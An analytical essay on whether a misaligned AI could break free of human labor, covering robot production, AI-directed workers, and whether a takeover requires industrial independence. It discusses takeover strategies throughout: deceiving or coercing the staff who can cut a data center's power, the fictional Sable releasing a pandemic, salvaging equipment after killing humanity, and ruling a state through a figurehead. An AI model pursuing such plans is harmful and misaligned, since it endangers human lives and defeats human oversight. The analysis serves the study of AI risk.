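In Lee's thought experiment about the chip industry, the workers vanish and the textbooks remain. It is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has written down. Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. AI Impacts adds that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organizations have found it difficult to copy.

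One of Cotra's two replies is that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it would be profitable. Lee is unsure that it would be. He suspects that chip plants have automated most of their routine tasks and keep people for when a machine breaks. When Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned how hard it is to find trained workers for new plants in America, Lee suggested that the main obstacle might be moving the expertise out of Taiwan. If so, Cotra's case is stronger, because an AI that had learned the expertise could work in every new plant at once, which would be worth far more than the salaries it saved.

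Cotra also replies that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn a new job as a person would, by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error. It would probably learn much faster than the ordinary people in Lee's thought experiment. But the time each trial takes would limit its speed, and it would have to restart the chip industry before its existing chips wore out. If the chips last six years and the restart takes ten, it would run out of chips.

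A cautious AI would therefore want to practice while people were still around. AI Impacts argues that people would notice this more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its goals, because a chip plant is hard to hide. That is true of a secret plant, but if Cotra is right about the incentives, the AI could practice openly in ordinary companies' plants, and the owners would be pleased with the results.

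Even an AI that could run the chip plants would need many small jobs done elsewhere. Lee thinks robots could often do 99 percent of a task but would need a person nearby for the remaining 1 percent. Those people can't all live in one town, because the work is in mines, forests and crawl spaces around the world. GLOBAÏA's map has 394 sites, including mines, plants and offices. If each needed just 100 people, the total would be 39,400, not counting power lines, ships or smaller suppliers.

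Collier asked who would bother to automate all these upstream jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of them, so nobody would have to automate each one separately. She compares this to language models, which learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because their training was broad. The comparison is reasonable for the skills involved, but a robot, unlike a language model, can't be in a thousand places at once. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. That improvement took much longer than the first impressive demonstrations suggested. How good the robots are and how fast factories could make them are further questions.

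### Workers with cameras and earpieces

An AI could get around the shortage of skilled workers before it had good robots. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which about a thousand people do unskilled physical work to sustain a population of AIs. The workers wear cameras and earpieces, and the AIs tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but that it would take tens of millions of workers.

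Reaching this milestone would weaken specialists' bargaining power. If the technicians at a power plant walked out, the AI could hire almost any able-bodied person and talk them through the job. This would work best for jobs where the hard part is knowing what to do, and less well for jobs like welding, where a beginner with perfect instructions still makes a bad weld.

So far, AI has had little effect on this kind of work. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 76 million energy workers in 2024, more than half of them in applied technical roles such as electrician, pipefitter and power-line worker. It finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for them. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) reports that 40 percent of data center operators see reducing human error as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points in a year. These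 findings are a baseline from today's AI, which mostly doesn't talk to workers through earpieces, and they don't show how much a superhuman system could change this work.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would advise each of them in real time, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The estimate assumes that workers become about twice as productive, that better-run organizations triple output, and that the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. Together these would raise output by a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

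Each factor is plausible, but each may be too high:

- The doubling from better workers relies partly on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. Part of that gap comes from strength, dexterity and experience, which an earpiece can't supply.
- The tripling compares top firms with average ones. Top firms may also have better machines and better staff, and the estimate has already counted better staff once.
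- The last doubling assumes that former office workers would take manual jobs and have equipment to use. A common rule of thumb in economics is that, with the same machines, output grows with the number of workers raised to the power of about 0.6. Doubling the workers would then raise output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5 times.

If better workers multiply output by 1.5, better organization by 2 and extra workers by 1.5, output would be 4.5 times as high. Forethought might answer that AI could direct people better than any human manager has, which would push the estimate back up. But all of Forethought's evidence compares people with other people, so it can't show how large that extra gain would be.

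A tenfold increase in output would also not cut the AI's need for people tenfold, because part of the increase comes from adding workers. On Forethought's figures, each worker would produce 2 × 3 = 6 times as much, so a job that takes 30 million people today would take 5 million, or 10 million on the lower figures. AI direction could therefore make the workforce much easier to replace, but the AI would still depend on millions of people.

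### Thousands of helpers or a whole society

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, and Lee did not dispute this. Whether the guess is right depends on who is counted. The electricity sector employs 22.6 million people worldwide, according to IEA figures in Power Peak Digest, but they serve all electricity users. If AI used 2 percent of the world's electricity, its proportional share of those workers would be about 450,000. Chip plants, mines, construction and shipping would add more, perhaps bringing the total to a few million. The total reaches tens of millions if it includes the people who provide those workers with food, housing, education and medical care.

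An AI that depended on people for years would need this larger group. The IEA expects two out of three energy workers hired by 2035 to replace people who retire. In nuclear power, 1.7 workers are close to retirement for every young worker who joins. If an AI took over the power plants but let the schools close, it would run short of operators within a generation.

The number of workers also matters because a small workforce can keep a secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that someone exposes it that year is about 10 percent with 1,000 people, 63 percent with 10,000, and practically 100 percent with a million. A thousand people would also be cheap to pay, at $200 million a year for salaries of $200,000 each, and an AI could threaten or deceive the ones it couldn't buy. Cotra therefore thinks it matters a lot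 whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, since a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough in the second case.

But tens of millions of people can keep an AI running just by going to work, without being in on a plot. A lineman repairs the grid for hospitals and homes as well as data centers, and gets paid for it whatever the AI is planning. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* makes the point sarcastically, asking why a superintelligence would want to get rid of people who already spend their waking hours building its server farms. As long as nobody saw a reason to stop, the AI could rely on a large workforce as easily as a small one.

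If people did see a reason, those who could act fastest would matter most. Staff at a data center or its local utility could disconnect the data center in minutes, while a walkout by chip engineers might take years to have the same effect. An AI seeking control would therefore have to win over, deceive or replace the people with access to the switches, and the managers and officials who give them orders. That may be a few thousand people, roughly the ones whose trust Agent-5 works to gain in *AI 2027*. Persuading them might be enough at this stage, though AI Impacts is right that persuading everyone with a relevant skill would be much harder.

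Dependence on human labor is a stronger limit on what an AI could do after taking control. It would have to keep most people alive and maintain an economy large enough to train the next generation of electricians. People could also still call a general strike. A strike by power workers could shut down the AI within days, but it would also cut off power to hospitals and water pumps, and the AI could threaten worse. The AI's dependence would therefore give people bargaining power, but not necessarily enough to regain control.

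Yamakawa (2024) suggests in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that humanity might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep the leverage that comes from AI needing human workers, but warns that this could entrench a conflict between people and AIs that want to survive. The paper estimates that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but this is weak evidence because it comes from asking language models to rate how difficult each technology would be. The leverage will shrink as companies automate, whether or not any AI is trying to escape it. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of work that AI depends on and track how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Governments would need a count like that to know whether the AI still depended on a whole society or only on a workforce small enough to buy.

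## Robots and factories: how fast could an AI-run industry grow?

An AI could stop depending on human workers only if machines did their jobs. In the AI 2027 scenario, special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers worldwide shipped a little over 5,000 humanoid robots a month. Reaching the scenario's rate would take an almost 200-fold increase in just over two years, although its robots come in many shapes, not only humanoid.

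### Robots in late 2026

Even the number of humanoid robots now being shipped is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the world total for the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000. Figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply about 24,000. A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone but did not disclose its method, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Even a single company's total depends on what is counted. Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold.

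Counterpoint counted another 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The firm expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure, which would mean shipments are doubling roughly every seven months. Little of this growth comes from factory work. In the first half of the year, more than 60 percent of humanoids went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics, about 4,000 robots in total.

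American companies are far behind. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so an AI building robots in the United States would start from a much lower base than the world total suggests.

Humanoid robot prices vary widely. UBTECH, which sells mainly to manufacturers, earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or a little over $100,000 each including services. AgiBot, the largest producer, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had total revenue of about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its average price was therefore probably no more than about $31,000 per humanoid, but many of these are small models for shows and research.

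There is less evidence about how long robots last. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes they work around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours, and that yearly maintenance costs a third of the purchase price. A car driven for that many hours at 30 miles an hour would cover almost 800,000 miles. If robots lasted only one year, factories would have to replace the whole fleet annually before they could add to it.

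Robot hands are improving quickly but are still unreliable. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The next version, released in November, closed a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75 percent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent, as 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

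*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the model of that name and a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, with a 96 percent success rate. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one real factory job by itself, but not how quickly or for how long. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not publish the number of attempts, the time per task or the speed of the line. With a 96 percent success rate per step, a robot would complete a job with 20 such steps in a row without a mistake only 44 percent of the time.

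The same robots might do much more with better control software, so these results don't show the limits of the hardware. A superhuman system could probably write that software after some practice with real objects, but it would still need enough robots to control.

### Doubling times

If a stock of robots doubles every *T* years, its size after *t* years is *N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *N*₀ is the starting number. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million is a 1,000-fold increase, which takes about ten doublings because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take about ten years if the stock doubled every year, or about 20 months if it doubled every two months.

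A hundred thousand robots would add little to the existing factory workforce, so the early doublings would depend on how fast human-staffed industry could switch to making robots. Later growth would depend on how fast robots could make more robots. Evidence about one phase may not apply to the other.

Recent growth isn't a good guide to either phase. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that humanoid production was doubling every six months up to 2025. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they consider the trend unreliable because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They put more trust in the figures for four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security. Production of four-legged robots reached about 81,000 in 2025 and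 was doubling every ten months.

### The wartime record

People who expect fast growth often point to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and planes. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth in output before and after several sudden increases in demand. The last column of the table converts the growth rates after these increases into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
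|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

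Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, the shock made the yearly growth multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. That range excludes rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower.

The American figures show how quickly a country can increase output of one product if its government redirects the economy. But much of that growth came from switching existing factories, supplied by existing steel mills, from cars to tanks and planes. Growth of that kind ends when there is nothing left to convert, so a robot economy that kept doubling would also need new mills and mines.

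Synthetic rubber is closer to that situation because the United States had almost no such industry before the war. Building one took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligences could convert industry about five times as fast as people did in World War II, and calls this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. At that speed, the rubber industry would have taken about ten months and Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run about seven. Some recent projects have been about that fast. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, according to Denain and Rivière, and Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production in eight. But both companies already knew how to make cars. If the factor of five applied to growth in output instead, wartime tank production would have doubled about every five weeks.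 Sustaining that would require adding capacity much faster than companies can build or convert factories today.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière also ask what would slow a large increase in robot production. They assume that people manage the expansion and that robots do not yet help build robots, so their estimates are conservative for a world with superhuman AI.

They find that the floor space and workers needed would be manageable. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

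Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility. They assume it could make 6,000 robots a year, which is 60 percent of its target. It currently makes between 150 and 500, so its output would have to grow 12 to 40 times. Car factories are better evidence for the estimate, since they make about as many vehicles per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume for robots.

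The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in the Epoch AI estimate has six planetary reducers. World production is about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry got any. That is about ten times as many humanoids as Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

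Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10 to 30 times after a large enough shock, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision of chip manufacturing. That would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, but other parts would run short first. By their figures, the world's torque sensors would be enough for only 1.25 million humanoids a year, and its servo motors for about 4.5 million. Those figures probably understate what suppliers could make, but several industries would still have to grow together.

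Denain and Rivière think that if the shock came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and say more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. An estimate based on wartime growth rates alone was 10 to 30 million. Market forecasts, which presumably don't allow for superhuman AI, are much lower. IDC (2026) expects about 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030.

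In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier than in the Epoch AI scenario. Simpler robots could make up much of the difference. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. These don't need 20 precision joints, but they can't do most of an electrician's job.

### Converting the car industry by weight

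Todd gets a much larger number. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if converted car factories could make half that total weight in robots, they would produce 135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80, or about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks production might reach that level in less than five years.

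But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is in its body, and the machines that press and weld car bodies would be little help in making finger joints. Building a billion humanoids a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take 6 billion reducers a year, 2,000 times current production. Todd recognizes that some other part could become the bottleneck and asks readers who know about manufacturing for help.

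One reader replied that materials and suppliers limit production far more often than the final factory does, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The reader also said that such precise machines are built by hand, which is no longer true of humanoids. Unitree had made about 18,000 by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), and AgiBot had made 20,000 by September. The point about suppliers is still good, and it matches what Denain and Rivière found about reducers.

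Todd also estimates that without converted car factories, robot production starting at 10,000 a year and doubling annually would take 17 years to reach a billion a year. He guesses that a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones, which would shorten the 17 years to about two to eight. That range depends mostly on his guess about superintelligence rather than on evidence about factories.

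### Estimates of a one-year doubling

For the later phase, when AI and robots can do all the work, Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the machines would take to double. Both give about a year.

One method divides the value of American manufacturing's equipment and buildings, $5.4 trillion, by the value manufacturing adds each year, $2.6 trillion, which gives about two years. (Forethought's text gives both figures in billions but must mean trillions, and a summary table in the same note inverts the division.) Forethought then assumes that superhuman management would make production two to four times as fast.

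The two-year figure has errors in both directions. If new machines started work immediately, their output would compound, and the stock of machines would double in about 1.4 years. But doubling would take longer because wages make up roughly half of production costs and some output would have to replace worn-out machines. Forethought expects running factories day and night to offset the labor costs.

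A more serious problem is that the calculation is in dollars. Value added in manufacturing includes medicines, soft drinks and airliners. A bottling plant might earn back its cost in two years, but it can't make another bottling plant. An industry needs machine tools, furnaces and transformers in the right proportions to double itself, and only a small part of today's industry makes them.

Forethought's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to one or two years, mainly because new factories would be needed and building them quickly is expensive. It then halves that estimate because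 AI would do the design and management at almost no cost.

This method depends heavily on the price of a robot. At AgiBot's average of $31,000 or less, the payback time would be under seven weeks, but a low price does not make a robot that dances in a theme park any more able to build other robots. The calculation also uses today's wages, which reflect how scarce workers are. With hundreds of millions of robots available, an extra one would earn much less. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the comparison with factory capital.

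Forethought's main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years". At three years each, ten doublings would take 30 years if growth never sped up.

*AI 2027* supports a one-year doubling with a calculation about weight. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh 1.5 million tons. To estimate the factory's weight, *AI 2027* compares it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It would therefore produce its own weight in cars in less than five months.

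However, the factory gets its steel, chips and many other parts from suppliers. If the share of their plants, mines and power stations that serves the factory weighed five times as much as the factory itself, the whole system would take about 2.4 years to produce its own weight. Five is only an illustration, but counting the suppliers at all lengthens the estimate.

The agreement between Forethought and *AI 2027* is also weaker evidence than it seems, because *AI 2027* cites an earlier Forethought report in its appendix and basically agrees with it.

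### Why growth might speed up

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, a pattern called a learning curve. Todd notes that solar energy became about 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of production. If robots did the same, ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

At that rate, the cost halves about every three doublings. Forethought gives the same figure for the whole economy and expects the cost of robots to halve every one to five doublings.

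If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time halves. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and the tenth takes about six weeks. The total is 5.4 years, compared with ten years if the doubling time stayed constant. If the doubling time instead halved after every one to five doublings, which is Forethought's range, the total would be between about two years and seven and a half.

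The growth in robot numbers cannot keep accelerating forever. Forethought's most aggressive extrapolation ends with the number of robots doubling in less than a second, so Forethought uses animals as a guide to the maximum speed. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These comparisons show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but animals grow from food that other living things have already made, while robots need refined metal and chips.

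Learning curves also measure cost, and a cheaper robot doesn't necessarily take less time to make. Suppose the same improvements occurred, but no doubling could take less than six months because a factory took at least that long to build. The ten doublings would then take six and a half years. Once doublings reached the six-month limit, further savings would make the robots cheaper without making growth any faster.

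### Delays that planning can cut

Construction time matters more as everything else gets faster. Suppose a factory takes *D* months to build and, once running, makes enough equipment for a copy of itself every *R* months. The monthly growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = e^(−*gD*)/*R*, and the doubling time is 0.69/*g* months. If construction takes nine months and a running factory needs twelve months to make the equipment for a copy, the industry doubles about every 13 months.

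Now suppose AI makes the running factories twelve times as productive, so each can equip a copy of itself every month, but construction still takes nine months. The doubling time falls only to 3.7 months. If construction took no time, the doubling time would be three weeks.

Better planning could remove a lot of construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in eight months, while similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries. Concrete hardens at the same speed in both places, so most of the difference probably comes from permits, design, scheduling and the supply of workers and parts. A superhuman system could finish the designs in hours and arrange for each part to arrive on the day the builders need it. It would still need governments to grant permits, but in *AI 2027* they waive the red tape.

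An AI could shorten other delays but not eliminate them. Engineers conventionally assume that concrete reaches its design strength after 28 days. Heat and additives can speed this up, and a steel-framed building needs less concrete. A container ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific. Planes are much faster but can't carry anything as large as a steel mill. Putting suppliers near the factory would work better, and Denain and Rivière point out that many of Chinese robot makers' suppliers are already in the same industrial areas as they are.

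Production of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, is harder to speed up. An AI could take some machine tools from existing industries, which is another form of conversion. To get more, it would have to wait for toolmakers to expand, and they would need machine tools to make parts for the new ones.

New mines often take more than a decade to open. Exploration, permits and financing account for much of that time, but building the mine and its ore-processing plant still takes years. *AI 2027* predicts that the robot economy will use human mines and scrap at first, and will have found new deposits by the time it outgrows them. That is reasonable for common metals. A hundred million robots at Todd's 80 kilograms each would weigh 8 million tons, about as much as the cars the world makes in three weeks. Their factories and power plants would need far more metal, and rare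 materials for motors and chips could run short much sooner.

### Self-driving cars and delivery robots

Timothy Lee gives self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots as examples of slow progress, and they suggest that factory capacity may not be what holds robots back. Car companies could have made many more self-driving cars years ago, but the software was not reliable enough. Todd thinks robot production could grow very quickly, but he also expects institutions to require better-than-human performance in some areas, which could hold demand back for years.

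A robot with a high success rate can still fail often. If it performs 1,000 actions a day with 96 percent reliability, it fails 40 times a day. At 99 percent it fails ten times a day, and at 99.99 percent about once every ten days. Someone has to deal with each failure, so a factory full of robots at 96 or 99 percent reliability would still need people nearby.

This history is less discouraging if the AI is superhuman. Much of the delay came from software that couldn't handle rare situations, which a much more intelligent system should handle better. Factories are also easier than roads, because engineers can arrange them to suit the robots and a mistake such as dropping a bracket wastes a few seconds rather than risking a death in traffic. A government that wanted weapons quickly might not insist on the safety standards that slowed self-driving cars.

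But intelligence alone would not reveal every weakness in the machines. If a joint tends to fail after 10,000 hours of use, the fault would take almost 14 months to appear in a robot working around the clock. Engineers can find some faults earlier by running parts harder than usual, though this doesn't always reproduce normal wear. An AI that built a million robots a month without waiting for test results could have more than 13 million with the same bad joint before the first one failed.

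## Strike early or build first: does takeover require industrial independence?

An AI that waited for factories to turn out a million robots a month would depend for years on people who might discover what it wanted. If it attacked sooner, it would have to survive without those factories. An AI has industrial independence when its supply of power, chips and repairs no longer depends on human cooperation. A low-infrastructure strike is a decisive attack that comes before industrial independence and needs little equipment of the attacker's own. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds first. Some writers think an AI could skip the building stage, and others think that skipping it would be suicidal.

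### The case for an early strike

The best-known statement of the first view is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Its second point is that a capable enough system with a moderately good connection to the outside world would easily gain overpowering abilities "independent of human infrastructure". Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular nanotechnology. He writes that losing to such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

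Yudkowsky expects the AI to have its own infrastructure, in a form small enough to build quickly and hide. The same technology would serve as the weapon and replace power plants and chip factories, so the AI would strike and become independent at almost the same time. This depends on inventing the technology fast. If the experiments took ten years, the AI would still have to build first, though in a laboratory rather than a factory.

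The takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is slower. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and gains the use of 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud or blackmail. It spends about five months gathering money and helpers and sabotaging rival AI projects. It cannot reach some military laboratories, and an AI from one of them could ruin its plans, so it causes a pandemic long before it can manage without people.

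The pandemic kills a tenth of humanity within six months. Sable leaves the rest alive because it still needs people to keep its data centers running. The survivors depend on it for treatment and give it every GPU in the world, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Factories then make humanoid robots to fill the empty jobs. Sable becomes superintelligent about three years after leaving the laboratory and invents molecular factories in roughly a week. The remaining people die only after Sable can do without them.

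Sable strikes early but doesn't kill everyone until late in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*) that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They think it equally possible that Sable would have improved itself to superintelligence at the start, which would have removed the middle of the story.

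The middle of the scenario can be checked against evidence about industry, and it is difficult but not absurd. If a tenth of the world's 76 million energy workers died, Sable would have to replace 7.6 million people in that sector alone. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. At that rate, with one robot per worker, filling the gap would take two and a half to five years. It would take less time if the robots worked day and night, but the factories making them would be losing workers to the same pandemic.

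Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on such details. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they describe the story as one of many routes to the same end, and say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing. In one alternative they sketch, people do the building. Companies gradually build AI into the whole economy and patch its faults as they go, until one day the AIs could cut humanity out if they coordinated. A hundred stories would be strong evidence only if they could fail for different reasons. If every one of them includes a period when the AI needs human workers, a single obstacle could stop them all.

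### Why killing everyone could be suicidal

AI Impacts replies to Yudkowsky that both sides can lose a war. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI", the post says, using the abbreviation for transformative AI. If everyone fell over dead tomorrow, humanity would lose, but the AI probably would too, because nobody would run its power plants or make its chips.

AI Impacts accepts that a very intelligent AI might work out how to do all those jobs, but thinks it could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them, so killing everyone first would put its own future at risk. Good robots would help, but the AI would also need the skills to use them, just as most people have hands that could repair a turbine but very few know how. People could test for these skills by asking an AI to show that it could rebuild itself from scratch, but AI Impacts calls this an obviously dangerous request.

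The argument gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. It gives it no reason to leave them in charge.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it leaves out the AI's point of view, and so misses partial solutions that an AI trying to survive would find. For example, the AI could live off what people left behind, or keep some people alive to work for it.

### Living off what people leave behind

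An AI that had killed everyone would have the world's solar panels, batteries, spare parts and chips to itself. It would need only a site with its own power, not the grid. If it ran on 2,000 GPUs, as Sable does at first, they would use about 2.4 megawatts around the clock, or 1.2 kilowatts each with cooling. A solar farm rated at 12 megawatts produces about that much on average, though it would need batteries for the night. Many solar farms are ten times as large, and their panels typically last 25 years or more.

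Replacing chips would be less urgent than their normal lifetime of five to seven years suggests. If the AI collected a million GPUs, used 2,000 at a time and wore out each set in six years, it would have enough for 3,000 years. Stored chips would not last that long, but the AI might need only a few decades. When it had to make new ones, it could use slower and simpler machines than today's chipmakers use, because it would not have to compete on price.

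Robots would be harder to keep going. Suppose a robot lasts three years and spends half its time on repairs and maintenance. That leaves 18 months for building more robots. The number of robots grows if building one takes less than 18 months of robot labor, and shrinks to zero if it takes more. Assembling a robot from salvaged motors and gearboxes would probably take much less than 18 months. Making those parts from ore, with only a few hundred robots to run the mines and furnaces, might take far more. The AI would also have to learn how to make them before the salvage ran out.

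Makeshift robots would also tend to be clumsier than the ones that built them, so quality could fall with each generation. An AI with only one robot could lose everything if that robot fell down the stairs, but a few thousand good robots spread over several sites would let it survive many accidents. The AI's size would also matter. One that needed 200,000 GPUs to think well would require a hundred times as much power, and the same million chips would last it only 30 years.

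An AI that attacks early could therefore survive by salvaging existing equipment, and its chances would improve as companies deploy more robots. The strategy would still be risky, because the AI would have to destroy humanity without wrecking the equipment it needs, and then learn dozens of trades without human help.

Forcing survivors to work would give the AI skilled workers from the first day. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to win over or enslave everyone with a relevant skill worldwide. A smaller group might be enough for salvage, but it could not run a chip industry. Lee makes a related point about Cotra's idea of a thousand workers with earpieces. If an AI needed only a thousand workers, he says, it could use robots that broke down once a week and constantly repair them. A larger workforce would need a whole society to support it, and the more people the AI killed, the less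 of that society would remain.

### What a strike would be for

Killing everyone requires more industry than any other goal an AI might have for a strike. The table compares it with three others.

| Aim | Industry the AI needs of its own | Whom or what it still depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Enough to run and replace everything, or enough robots and salvage to start from | Its machines | The machines wear out before it can replace them |
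| Disarm people, so that they cannot attack it or build a rival | Little at first, more to keep them disarmed | Workers who supply power and chips | The workers stop, or people rearm |
| Coerce people with threats | Only what makes the threats believable | The same workers | People refuse, or strike back |
| Seize a state | Almost none, because the state has its own | Soldiers, officials and workers who keep obeying | The army splits, or other states intervene |

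Even if an AI disabled every army in the world, it would still need people to run the power stations that supply it, so it would also have to pay, deceive or threaten them.

AI Impacts' argument implies that an AI that could not keep running without people cannot convincingly threaten to kill all of them, at least if they know how much it depends on them. It could still threaten one city, or one engineer's family. People could threaten in turn to switch off its power, and each side would wait to see whether the other gave in. The AI would probably be better at judging how far to push, but such a standoff can also go wrong by accident.

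Seizing a state avoids most of these problems. Joseph Stalin took control of the Soviet Union without building a rival economy. He used his post as general secretary to promote loyal officials, made and broke a series of alliances, and relied on railways, factories and police that already existed. When a country changes rulers, most people go to work the next day. An AI that ruled through a human figurehead could also benefit from people continuing to work, and its subjects might not know that anything had changed.

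Even after an AI seized one state, however, other governments could attack it or build a stronger AI. If the state had nuclear weapons, those governments would hesitate, which would give the AI time to build the industry it had not needed for the seizure. For an AI seeking control of the world, the choice between striking early and building first is partly a false one, because it could seize a state early in order to build industry.

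### Numbers in place of genius

In a post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky arrives at a similar plan without assuming that AI is any smarter than people. He estimates several hundred million copies by assuming that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a combined 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each.

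Such a population would be more than a thousand times the size of Intel's or Google's staff and over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and Karnofsky thinks their "virtual economy" might become at least as large as the human one. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization through the internet alone, a situation few people would consider safe despite the distance.

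People could still bomb or disconnect the data centers, so the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario try to acquire an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. Once the headquarters had weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, and they might be unsure how serious the threat was. AIs elsewhere would wait, like people who dislike their government but don't rebel until they have a real chance of winning.

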